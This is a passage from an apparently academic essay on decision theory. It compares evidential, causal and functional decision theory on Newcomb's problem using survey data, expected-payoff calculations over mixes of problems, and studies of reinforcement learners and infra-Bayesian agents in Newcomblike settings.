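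A reader with a small lingering doubt might therefore condemn Causey while applying CDT correctly, but that doubt wouldn't explain condemning Evidentia. Defenders of EDT need a different explanation, and Elga mentions one. Neutra remembers whether she received the shocks last week, and readers who imagine the scene from her point of view may forget that Evidentia doesn't know this. Elga thinks a full defence of either rule has to explain why people find the opposite answer tempting.

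*How to not do decision theory backwards*, a forum essay, goes further and argues that feeling an option is right can't justify choosing it. The essay describes a friend who plays an unfamiliar dice game because playing "just seemed super intuitive", and who then picks odds that would make playing sensible. The friend should have started with the odds. The essay likewise recommends using a reaction to a case only to find possible reasons, then judging those reasons on their merits. The smoking lesion suggests that people shouldn't choose an act merely because it would be good news. A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy suggests that a guaranteed match between two choices matters, even if neither causes the other. Someone drawn to both reasons has to decide whether the guaranteed match is more than good news.

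An obvious reply is that a strong reaction may reflect a good reason that nobody has put into words. According to the essay, this can happen but probably doesn't happen reliably in decision theory, because people seldom find out whether such hunches were right. A chess player with a hunch about a move learns within minutes how it turned out, but nobody has had that kind of practice with predictors and boxes.

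But the essay's method may not avoid the difficulty, because general reasons can seem compelling and still be wrong. "Choose the option that pays more in every state" sounds convincing until someone describes a case in which the choice affects the state. Reactions to such cases led people to add the condition that the choice must not affect the state. If reactions to cases can correct a principle, they deserve more weight than the essay gives them, at least when nearly everyone shares them.

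### How people answer

Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. PhilPapers, a website that indexes philosophical research, has twice asked professional philosophers which option they accept or lean towards. The 2009 figures below come from its *Preliminary Survey results* and the 2020 figures from its *Survey Results*.

| Survey | One box | Two boxes | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 (931 people) | 21.3% | 31.4% | 47.4% |
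| 2020 (1,071 people) | 31.2% | 39.0% | 30.8% |

The table does not show that one-boxing became more popular. In 2009, "other" included people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer. The 2020 percentages leave out such people, who made up 714 of the 1,785 respondents. The 2020 survey also covered a different population, and respondents could endorse more than one answer. For comparisons over time, PhilPapers matches departments or follows the same people, and counts only those who gave a single answer.

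A rough comparison is still possible. In 2009, 60 per cent of the 490 people who took a side favoured two-boxing. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post, reports that in departments like those in the earlier survey, 43 per cent favoured two-boxing and 28 per cent favoured one-boxing in 2020. Two-boxers were therefore about 61 per cent of those who took a side, so opinion in these departments seems to have hardly changed.

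The post also reports that 73 per cent of the 48 decision theorists in the 2020 survey favoured two-boxing and 21 per cent one-boxing. Specialists may favour two-boxing because they understand the arguments better, or because they learned the subject from people who favoured it. The results are consistent with both explanations, and the sample is small.

This disagreement weakens the claim that the right answer is obvious, though it doesn't show that the problem has no right answer. Philosophers can agree much more closely about an imaginary case. In the 2020 survey, 63 per cent would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and 13 per cent would not.

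Other people's answers depend heavily on how researchers present the problem. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two experiments built around a game show. The host offers each contestant $1,000. A machine that has made two million predictions without an error has already paid $1,000,000 into the contestant's bank account if it predicted that the contestant would refuse. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 participants refused the $1,000, which amounts to one-boxing. In the second, 61 of 92 took it.

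The researchers had made three changes. They added a sentence saying that the machine collects information about people before they arrive at the show. They asked comprehension questions about outcomes in which the machine is wrong, as well as those in which it is right. And they recruited participants through a different website. The researchers think the extra questions mattered most, because these remind people that the money is either in the account already or not. But they made all three changes at once, so the experiments don't show which one mattered. They also excluded about 71 per cent of recruits each time for failing to follow instructions or answer the checking questions correctly, so the people who remained may not be typical.

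Their explanation is that people tend to treat a very strong correlation as a causal connection, even if they would never say that a choice can alter the past. Even a very slight belief of this kind would be enough for CDT to recommend one-boxing. If c is the chance that the choice determines whether the million is there, one-boxing gains $999,000 with probability c and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − c, so it has the higher expected payoff whenever c is above one in 1,000. Dilip Ninan has argued along these lines that the attraction of one-boxing is no evidence for EDT.

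This favours the second experiment, but a one-boxer could object to its design too, because the extra questions draw attention to mistakes that the machine has never made in two million attempts. Whichever version is better, the judgement of someone who has read only one description is weak support for a universal standard.

### Testing rules on realistic problems

If reactions to strange cases are so unreliable, decision rules may need better tests. A participant in an online forum discussion argued that people should write the rules out formally, turn them into programs and try them on real problems. The participant pointed out that human intelligence evolved without Newcomb's predictor, and that a rule that handles Newcomb's problem may be no use for deciding economic policy or what to have for dinner.

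That is good advice for choosing a rule to build into a system, since a program that one-boxes correctly but fails at ordinary choices is not much use. But limiting the tests to ordinary choices doesn't help someone who wants to know whether EDT or CDT is the correct standard. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that intuitions about familiar choices can't settle this, because the two theories give the same results in normal circumstances.

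Horwich rejects CDT on other grounds:

1. It is more complicated than EDT.
2. It implies that in some situations every available act would be irrational.
3. It has an arbitrary bias concerning time.
4. It separates what people ought to do from what they ought to hope for.

Causal decision theory (CDT) needs causal relations as well as probabilities, which is a real drawback. To the charge of bias, a defender of CDT can reply that the bias is in the world, because our choices affect the future and not the past. The objection that CDT gives unstable advice takes us back to strange cases, since the obvious example is the traveller whom Death awaits in Damascus or Aleppo. An argument against CDT that doesn't rely on Newcomb's boxes may therefore still need an equally fanciful story.

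The fourth ground concerns something defenders of CDT openly accept. Joyce says a two-boxer should take the extra $1,000 but would be glad to learn that they had refused it, since that would be evidence that the account was full. The game-show experiments tested whether ordinary two-boxers feel this way by asking participants to imagine they had forgotten their choice. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken the $1,000. Most of them evidently don't draw Joyce's distinction, although this doesn't show the distinction is mistaken.

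Critics of the call for realistic tests also argue that a strange case can reveal a fault that costs money in ordinary cases. One reply in the forum discussion described a stock-trading program that enters a market where hundreds or thousands of near-identical copies are already running. If the program doesn't use its own decisions to predict theirs, it will do worse than it could. For example, if it decides to sell because it expects the price to hold, and every copy makes the same decision for the same reason, the price will fall.

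The example shows that the program should expect its copies to act as it does, but this is not yet an objection to CDT, because a CDT user can forecast that the copies will sell and allow for the lower price. The rules recommend different acts only if each copy does better by selling whatever the others do, but all of them would do better if they all held. That is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Lewis's reply to philosophers who distrust "goofball cases" also relies on the claim that prisoner's dilemmas are common. His reply works only if prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems, which Woodward denies in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*. Anyone who says that the boxes reveal an everyday fault therefore has to identify an everyday choice in which the same fault causes a loss.

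### Predictors who reward greed

Another reason to ignore Newcomb's problem is that an equally strange case might favour the opposite behaviour. In *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, John Q (2016) asks whether it is worth becoming the kind of person who one-boxes. He thinks it obviously would be if the chance of meeting Newcomb's predictor were one in ten, since the expected gain is 0.1 × $999,000 = $99,900. But he puts the odds at a million to one against, and adds that any such being is just as likely to believe that "Greed is Good" and reward people who take everything on offer. He compares this to Pascal's wager, which argues for believing in God because the possible reward is so large. A common objection to the wager is that some other god might punish the same belief.

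To see how much the opposite predictor matters, suppose that it puts the million in the opaque box only for people it expects to two-box. Let p be the chance of meeting Newcomb's predictor and g the chance of meeting the one who rewards greed, and suppose that neither makes mistakes. Compared with being a two-boxer, being a one-boxer is worth

$999,000p − $1,001,000g.

| Chance of Newcomb's predictor (p) | Chance of the opposite predictor (g) | Value of being a one-boxer |
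|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0 | $99,900 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | $49,850 |
| 1 in a million | 0 | about $1 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | a loss of a fifth of a cent |

If the two predictors are equally likely, they almost cancel out, and two-boxing is slightly better because it always collects the extra $1,000. One-boxing becomes better as soon as p is more than about 0.2 per cent larger than g. But at odds of a million to one, the most anyone could gain is about a dollar, so John Q could reach his conclusion without the second predictor. The possibility of an opposite predictor matters more to someone who thinks predictors of some kind are fairly common but has no idea what they reward.

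Evidence about a particular predictor can show what it rewards. Zamfir, a commenter on the post, points out that by the time anyone faces the boxes, many earlier players will have left with $1,000 after two-boxing or $1,000,000 after one-boxing. A predictor that rewarded two-boxing would have produced the opposite record. Other commenters say that the record Zamfir describes would make them suspect a trick, such as someone changing the contents after the choice. That would also be a reason to favor one-boxing, because one-boxing would then cause the million to be there.

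But someone may learn the predictor's record too late to use it in deciding what sort of person to become. If the predictor judged their character last week, learning its record today gives them no chance to earn a better forecast. Evidence justifies cultivating a disposition only if it comes before the prediction and concerns predictors the person is likely to meet.

Ordinary people provide some evidence of this kind. Zamfir can predict a toddler's behaviour almost perfectly without superhuman powers. We also know something about what ordinary people want, whereas we can only guess at the motives of a superhuman being. The driver who finds Parfit's hitchhiker has a selfish reason to favour someone who will pay. A company hiring a negotiator may prefer someone who will take everything they can get. Which disposition does better therefore depends on how often a person meets each kind of predictor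 and how much is at stake.

John Q says if Newcomb's predictor appeared, he would admit he had bet wrong and take both boxes. His argument is about how to prepare for an unlikely event, and it doesn't settle whether two-boxing would be rational once the event had happened. Someone who knows they are facing Newcomb's predictor gains nothing from the thought that they might have met a different one.

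### Which discounts apply to which question

Someone choosing a rule to live by can therefore give Newcomb's problem little weight, because such problems are rare, other predictors might reward the opposite choice, and tests should arguably be realistic. But these reasons don't excuse a poor result for a rule offered as the standard of rational choice. Doubts about intuition and disagreement among philosophers weaken the claim that a particular answer is plainly irrational. Even so, people who disagree about that answer can agree on how much each rule would earn, and someone who only wants the money can use those figures.

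Causey passes several sockets a day in his building, so he can't dismiss them as unlikely. In a reply that Elga lists, defenders of CDT could agree that Causey would benefit from becoming someone who leaves the sockets alone, and that a critic may fairly blame him for not trying to change or for continuing to work there. They could still deny that this counts against CDT, which may be right about what to do at each socket. To refute CDT as a standard, the critic would have to show that touching a socket is irrational even after it has made its prediction, and the number of sockets in the building doesn't affect whether it is.

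## Optimising a rule over a mix of problems

Someone who wants a rule to live by, or to build into a machine, has to add up its results over all the problems its users will face. Give each problem i in the mix a weight wᵢ, such as its share of all the decisions a person will make. Let Vᵢ(r) be the average payoff in problem i to people who use rule r. The rule's score is then

Score(r) = Σ wᵢ · Vᵢ(r).

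Greene recommends this kind of weighted average for comparing rules when choosers have limited time and ability. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar score for learning programs. The score is a program's average performance across a set of environments that can simulate the program and respond to what it would do.

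The weights matter because no rule does best in every problem. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) proves a related result about choosers who are unsure what they will do, and concludes that the best a decision procedure can do is choose well often.

To compare rules r and s, subtract one score from the other:

Score(r) − Score(s) = Σ wᵢ · [Vᵢ(r) − Vᵢ(s)].

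A problem in which both rules do equally well adds nothing to this sum. Suppose that a person makes a million decisions and that two rules do equally well in all but one, which is Newcomb's problem. The comparison then depends entirely on that problem. At R = 0.9, the rule that one-boxes is ahead by $799,000, or an average of about 80 cents per decision. If the problem were rarer, the average lead would be smaller, but the same rule would still be ahead. A critic who thinks Newcomb's problem is too rare to affect the choice of rule therefore has to find another difference between the rules, such as their results in another problem or the effort needed to use them.

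### Newcomb's problem against the smoking lesion

The smoking lesion is an obvious candidate. Suppose that smoking is worth $1,000 to each person and that no noticeable urge tells people whether they have the lesion, so that EDT recommends abstaining. A person's rule has no effect on who has the lesion, so the disease costs the users of every rule the same on average, and we can leave it out. With rule-level scoring and R = 0.9, the average payoffs are:

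| Rule | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| One-box and abstain (EDT) | $900,000 | $0 |
| Two-box and smoke (CDT) | $101,000 | $1,000 |
| One-box and smoke (FDT) | $900,000 | $1,000 |

If a person meets N Newcomb problems and L lesion problems, EDT's lead over CDT is

$799,000N − $1,000L.

The two rules do equally well when there are 799 lesion problems for each Newcomb problem. If there were 2,000, CDT would be ahead by $1,201,000 per Newcomb problem.

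FDT avoids this trade-off. It earns $799,000 more than CDT in each Newcomb problem and $1,000 more than EDT in each lesion problem, so it scores highest of the three in any mix that contains both. EDT also avoids the trade-off if the tickle defence applies, because it then recommends smoking and all three rules score the same in the lesion problems.

The $799,000 figure depends on the forecast changing when the person's rule does. Neal's category-based forecasts don't change with the rule, so someone who switches from two-boxing to one-boxing loses $1,000, as a smoker does by abstaining. In this calculation, 799 meetings with a category-based predictor would cancel out one meeting with a predictor who reads people's rules. That is awkward for one-boxers, because the category-based predictor is the one existing technology could produce. It is unclear what FDT recommends in this case, so it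 may not avoid the loss.

Act-level scoring reverses the sign of the Newcomb term. With the contents of the boxes fixed, one-boxing yields $1,000 less than two-boxing, so N Newcomb problems contribute −$1,000N to a one-boxing rule's lead. Under this scoring, CDT beats EDT in both kinds of problem and beats FDT by $1,000 per Newcomb problem. The sign of the Newcomb term doesn't depend on N, so people who disagree about what to hold fixed can't settle their dispute by finding out how common predictors are.

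### Opposite predictors and running costs

A mix may also contain a predictor who pays $1,000,000 to anyone it expects to two-box in Newcomb's problem. If this predictor is also right 90 per cent of the time, two-boxers receive $900,000 on average and one-boxers $100,000. Each meeting costs one-boxers $800,000, almost exactly what they gain from meeting Newcomb's predictor. With G such meetings, the lead of a one-boxing rule is

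$799,000N − $800,000G.

One-boxing therefore has the higher score if N is more than about an eighth of one per cent larger than G.

No rule can avoid this tradeoff the way FDT avoids the one involving the lesion, because both predictors respond to what a person would do in the same problem and reward opposite answers. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness excludes the opposite predictor, but someone who expects to meet it still has to count its payouts when choosing a rule.

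The objection that Newcomb problems are rare is stronger when a rule costs something to use. Suppose the one-boxing rule takes more calculation and costs $1 more per decision. If f is the share of decisions that are Newcomb problems, the rule pays for itself when 799,000f is greater than 1, or about 1.25 Newcomb problems per million decisions. If the extra cost were a tenth of a cent, 1.25 per billion would be enough. A critic with estimates of the cost and the frequency could use this calculation to show that a one-boxing rule isn't worth having, even though it earns more from the boxes.

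### Identifying the problem first

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, suggested that people should look for the rule with the best trade-offs over the problems that they, or the machines they build, can expect to face. He was discussing the weak predictor, which fills the opaque box only if it can establish that a program will one-box.

Chris_Leong, who had raised the question of fairness, suspected that a rule that did well with the weak predictor would do badly elsewhere. Wei Dai replied with a construction:

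1. Suppose that one rule does well in problems like the weak predictor's and badly in others.
2. Suppose that another rule does badly in those problems and well in the others.
3. Build a combined rule that works out which kind of problem it faces and then follows whichever of the two rules suits it.
4. The combined rule is itself a decision rule, and it does well in both kinds.

The construction works if people can tell the problems apart. An opposite predictor could have its own boxes and fill the opaque one only for people it expects to two-box there. With R = 0.9, two-boxing earns $901,000 from this predictor and one-boxing earns $100,000. A person who recognises each predictor can one-box with Newcomb's and two-box with the other, earning about $900,000 from each.

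If the two look alike, people will make mistakes. Suppose that the combined rule identifies the predictor correctly nine times in ten, and that both predictors are still right about 90 per cent of its choices. How much this skill is worth depends on the mix:

| Share of predictors who are Newcomb's | Always one-box | Always two-box | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $820,500 |
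| 95% | $860,000 | $141,000 | $820,140 |

When the types of predictor are equally common, sorting them is well worth the effort. When 95 per cent of predictors are Newcomb's, the combined rule does worse than assuming they all are, because that assumption is right more often than the sorting is.

Recognising a predictor is also useless if it has already predicted what the person would do in a different problem and pays them on that basis. For example, the opposite predictor pays people it expects to two-box in Newcomb's problem. Someone may recognise this predictor at once, but whether they are paid depends on what their combined rule would do in Newcomb's problem.

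The weak predictor has to follow both how the program works out which predictor it faces and how it then chooses. If the program needs hours to identify the predictor, the box will be empty even if it then one-boxes. The program therefore needs a short test, which may be less reliable. So Wei Dai's construction doesn't guarantee a rule that does well in both kinds of problem, at least when the time spent on step 3 affects the payoff.

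### Choosing a program for a limited machine

The ideal of always choosing the best act ignores the time it takes to find that act. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), propose a different ideal, which they call bounded optimality. For a given machine M and a given task environment E, the designer should select the program l with the highest value of

V(l, M, E),

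where V is the program's performance in that environment and l can be any program the machine can run. The cost of thinking is already part of this value, since a program that answers too late performs badly.

They contrast this with three other standards. A perfectly rational agent chooses the best act at every instant, which is impossible in any complicated environment because calculation takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the act that would have been best when it began to think, but a chess program can meet that standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. A metalevel-rational agent chooses the best combination of thinking and acting in each decision, but working out how much to think also takes time and may be harder than the original decision.

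Selecting programs rather than acts can also change which behaviour is stable. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, players with unlimited computing power are in equilibrium only if they defect. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman on players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the machines essentially cooperate.

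Bounded optimality suits the problem of the $1 running cost, and it makes Wei Dai's proposal more precise by including the cost of sorting problems. Someone still has to describe the environment, including how often each problem occurs. In Russell and Subramanian's formal definition, the environment's next state depends only on its current state and the agent's action. A predictor who reads the agent's program before the agent acts doesn't fit that definition unless the description of the environment includes the program. A judge who wants to use their method on Newcomb's problem therefore has to include it, and in doing so chooses rule-level scoring.

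### Choosing one strategy from initial credences

A person's own beliefs can also supply the weights. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) responds to cases in which people who can't bind themselves to a plan make a series of individually sensible choices that ends in disaster. He rejects Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne's argument that such a disaster doesn't count against a decision rule if binding oneself would have prevented it.

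His alternative, cohesive decision theory, tells people to act on the strategy to which they would have bound themselves. A comprehensive strategy, CS, assigns one of the available acts to every possible decision problem. Its value is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) · u(wᵢ).

Here each wᵢ is a complete way the world might be (not a weight, as in the scoring formula), and u(wᵢ) is how much the person values it. The function ic gives the person's initial credences, their degrees of belief before any evidence. A person who is unsure what their initial credences were can average over the possibilities.

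This resembles the score for a mix, because a strategy gains more from handling a problem well if the person initially thinks they are likely to face that problem. The strategy also covers every problem at once, so a person can't see what is in a transparent box and then drop the plan that looked best beforehand.

Meacham leaves open whether the colon stands for a causal or an evidential connection between the strategy and the world. Greene argues that neither reading gives the results Meacham wants. On the evidential reading, a strategy of not smoking is evidence that the agent lacks the lesion, so the theory recommends not smoking, even though smoking is pleasant and harmless. On the causal reading, the theory recommends smoking, but whether it recommends one-boxing depends on the date. If the prediction is made at noon on 1 July 2017, a one-boxing strategy can influence it only if adopted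 before then. But initial credences are not based on any evidence about what time it is.

Let b be the initial credence that the prediction is still to come. With R = 0.9, the one-boxing strategy gains $799,000 with probability b and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − b, so it is better only if b exceeds 1/800. (Greene gives a threshold of 0.001 for an almost perfect predictor.) Suppose a person initially spreads their credence evenly over 1,000 possible days. The theory then recommends two-boxing if the predictor acts at the end of the first day (b = 1/1,000), but one-boxing if it acts at the end of the second (b = 1/500).

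Greene finds it hard to say what these credences should be, and he objects that the advice changes even though adopting a one-boxing rule in time would be equally profitable in both cases. The second objection seems more serious, because someone who thinks one-boxing is right because it is the more profitable rule has no reason to care whether the predictor worked on the first day or the second. The vagueness of the credences seems less of a problem, since people often have to work with vague probabilities and any value of b above 1/800 gives the same advice here.

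### When nobody knows the weights

A person may have no good estimate of how common predictors are. Suppose that someone will make 1,000 decisions, and knows only that they include either no Newcomb problems or five. The rest are lesion problems. Using the payoffs given earlier, the totals are:

| Rule | No Newcomb problems | Five Newcomb problems | Worst case | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
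| EDT | $0 | $4,500,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| CDT | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |

Regret is the amount by which a rule falls short of the better rule in the same mix. Someone who wants the best worst case should choose CDT, which guarantees $1,000,000. Someone who wants to keep the greatest possible regret as small as possible should choose EDT. To compare average payoffs, the person needs a probability q that the mix contains five Newcomb problems. EDT then has the higher average if

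4,500,000q > 1,000,000 + 500,000q,

which means that q is above one in four.

FDT would earn $1,000,000 in the mix with no Newcomb problems and $5,495,000 in the other. It does at least as well as the other rules in both, so none of the three criteria counts against it. Including FDT raises CDT's greatest regret to $3,995,000, because regret depends on which rules are compared.

No rule can avoid a trade-off between Newcomb's predictor and the opposite predictor, who pays people expected to two-box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a person will meet only one of these predictors. The worst-case expected payoff is $100,000 for one-boxers and $101,000 for two-boxers. The greatest regret is $800,000 for one-boxers and $799,000 for two-boxers. Maximising the worst-case expected payoff and minimising the greatest regret therefore both favour two-boxing by $1,000, even if the person has excellent evidence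 that 99 predictors in 100 are Newcomb's. The average payoff favours one-boxing once that share exceeds about 50.03 per cent.

Greene says in passing that a principle for decisions under ignorance, such as minimising the greatest regret, need not be followed when the probabilities are known. The example supports him, since someone who follows a rule that ignores good evidence about frequencies can give up hundreds of thousands of dollars on average to protect the last $1,000.

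People often know something about the weights but not their exact values. They can then calculate each rule's average payoff for every weight they consider possible and compare the rules by their lowest averages. In the mix with 1,000 decisions, suppose someone is sure only that q is at least 0.3. EDT's lowest average is $1,350,000 and CDT's is $1,150,000, so this cautious method favours EDT, although it favoured CDT when q could be zero.

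### What learning programs settle on

A program that learns from experience which choices earn the most might remove the need for these guesses. A value-based learner keeps an estimate of the payoff from each act, usually takes the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries the others. If the predictor predicts 90 per cent of individual acts correctly, the learner's one-boxing rounds average $900,000 and its two-boxing rounds $101,000, so it should learn to one-box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports experiments in which unmodified learners facing versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma learned the acts with the highest expected utility.

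The result changes if the predictor knows the program's policy (the probability of each act) but can't foresee an individual random choice. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study this kind of problem in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). They consider it more realistic for computer programs, which can act randomly enough to make a single choice unpredictable, even though someone with the source code can still work out the probabilities.

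In their version of the boxes, the transparent box holds 5 units and the opaque one holds 10 or nothing. If the program one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing then pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5. The policy as a whole earns

p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy earns |
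|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing in every row, so a learner that compares acts moves towards it. The program's total payoff falls with each step down the table, and by the time it always two-boxes, it gets half of what it could have had.

Bell and colleagues prove a general theorem that explains this. Suppose a learner eventually almost always takes the act with the highest estimated value, and its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. Then any policy it settles on must be ratifiable, which means that no other act would yield more given that policy. In their version of the boxes, always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that stops experimenting early may keep one-boxing, but only because it never finds out that two-boxing would yield 15.

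They illustrate the danger with self-driving cars. Suppose a car chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. The careful days may have far fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so careful driving looks better. But if all cars of that type always drove carefully, other drivers would learn this and cut in front of them, and journeys would take much longer. The daily experiment compares acts while other people's expectations stay the same, so it can't show the effects of a permanent policy.

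Learning can also fail when the best policy is ratifiable. In a coordination game against an opponent who uses the same policy, each player gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing B is ratifiable, so a learner may converge to it and get half the available payoff. In Death in Damascus, the best policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that always gives one act nearly all of the probability can't adopt that policy, and since no other policy is ratifiable, its policy never converges.

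Learners that vary their choices more gradually do better in some of these problems. In a version of Death in Damascus where dying in Aleppo is less bad, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two times in three. In simulations, these learners reliably found that policy if they reduced their experimentation slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three acts in which such learners almost surely never settle on a policy. The only ratifiable policy in that problem is to mix the acts equally, and each round of learning tends to push a learner away from that policy when it gets close.

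Despite these failures, a program can still learn to one-box when the predictor knows its policy. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that assign values directly to policies and come to favour the policy with the highest average return. We therefore can't use a program's experience to choose between act-level and rule-level scoring, because the designer has already made that choice by having the program record the payoffs of either acts or policies. Bell and colleagues still see a use for value-based learners, since they expect most real situations to depend only partly on the program's policy.

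### Experiments with a worst-case learner

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, test a program that evaluates whole policies and allows for unknown weights. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory that separates two kinds of uncertainty. Where there are grounds for assigning probabilities, the program averages over the possibilities as usual. Where there are none, it keeps a set of possible models, calculates each policy's expected payoff under every model, and selects the policy whose lowest expected payoff is highest. The same cautious method favoured EDT once q was known to be at least 0.3.

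When the program learns something, it carries forward the payoff its policy would have earned in the possibilities it has ruled out, so that its later choices remain consistent with the plan that looked best at the start. Meacham's strategies are meant to achieve the same consistency.

For their Newcomb test, Aryal and colleagues put $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The program selects a probability p of one-boxing, and a predictor with accuracy R forecasts one-boxing with probability

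p(2R − 1) + (1 − R).

The program's average payoff is $10 times this probability, plus $1 times the probability that it two-boxes. Raising p from 0 to 1 changes that average by 20R − 11 dollars, so one-boxing is better if R is above 0.55. At R = 0.9, always one-boxing earns $9 on average and always two-boxing earns $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 rounds, the program one-boxed when R was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below.

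This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers gave the program the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so, as they point out, it had nothing to learn. It one-boxed because it compared policies and treated the forecast as changing with the policy, and any program that did the same calculation would make the same choice. The test shows that the program can apply rule-level scoring when given the details of a problem, but not that it could discover a predictor for itself.

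A second experiment tests caution without a predictor. The program repeatedly chooses between two levers. Lever 1 gives 1 unit of reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism may change the probabilities every round, so the program can't rely on past results. The infra-Bayesian program always pulls lever 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, while lever 1 guarantees only 0.3.

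The researchers compare it with ordinary Bayesian programs, some of which start out certain that lever 1 is better and do worse. They acknowledge that a Bayesian program that treated all the allowed probabilities as equally likely would also pull lever 2. A program that minimised its greatest regret would too, since that regret is 0.3 per round for lever 2 and 0.5 for lever 1. The losing programs did poorly because of the beliefs the researchers gave them.

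The third experiment shows the benefits and drawbacks of caution. One lever yields 1 unit with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the program has to learn which is which. The levers differ in no other way in a safe world, but in a risky world the 0.7 lever also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian program does not assign a probability to the world being risky. Each Bayesian program starts with such a probability and always pulls the lever with the higher expected payoff. In the table, regret is the expected shortfall from the best policy for the true world.

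| Worlds that are risky | Program | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian program does exactly as well as a Bayesian program with accurate expectations, and far better than one with the false expectation that almost every world is safe. A Bayesian program that explores more, by acting on possible worlds drawn at random from its beliefs, does nearly as badly with the same false expectation (median regret 595.2). In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian program keeps avoiding a lever that is nearly always harmless, so its median regret is about 100 times that of the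 accurate Bayesian program.

The figures also show how much a person would need to know to do without the worst-case method. They fit a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull, in which case pulling the dangerous lever costs 9.6 units on average in a risky world, and avoiding the same lever costs 0.4 in a safe one. If a is the chance that the world is risky, avoiding it is better when

9.6a > 0.4(1 − a),

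so when a is above 4 per cent. The Bayesian program that failed had started at 1 per cent. A designer who could say only that the chance was somewhere between 10 and 99 per cent would already know enough to avoid the lever, and would need an exact figure only if the plausible range included 4 per cent.
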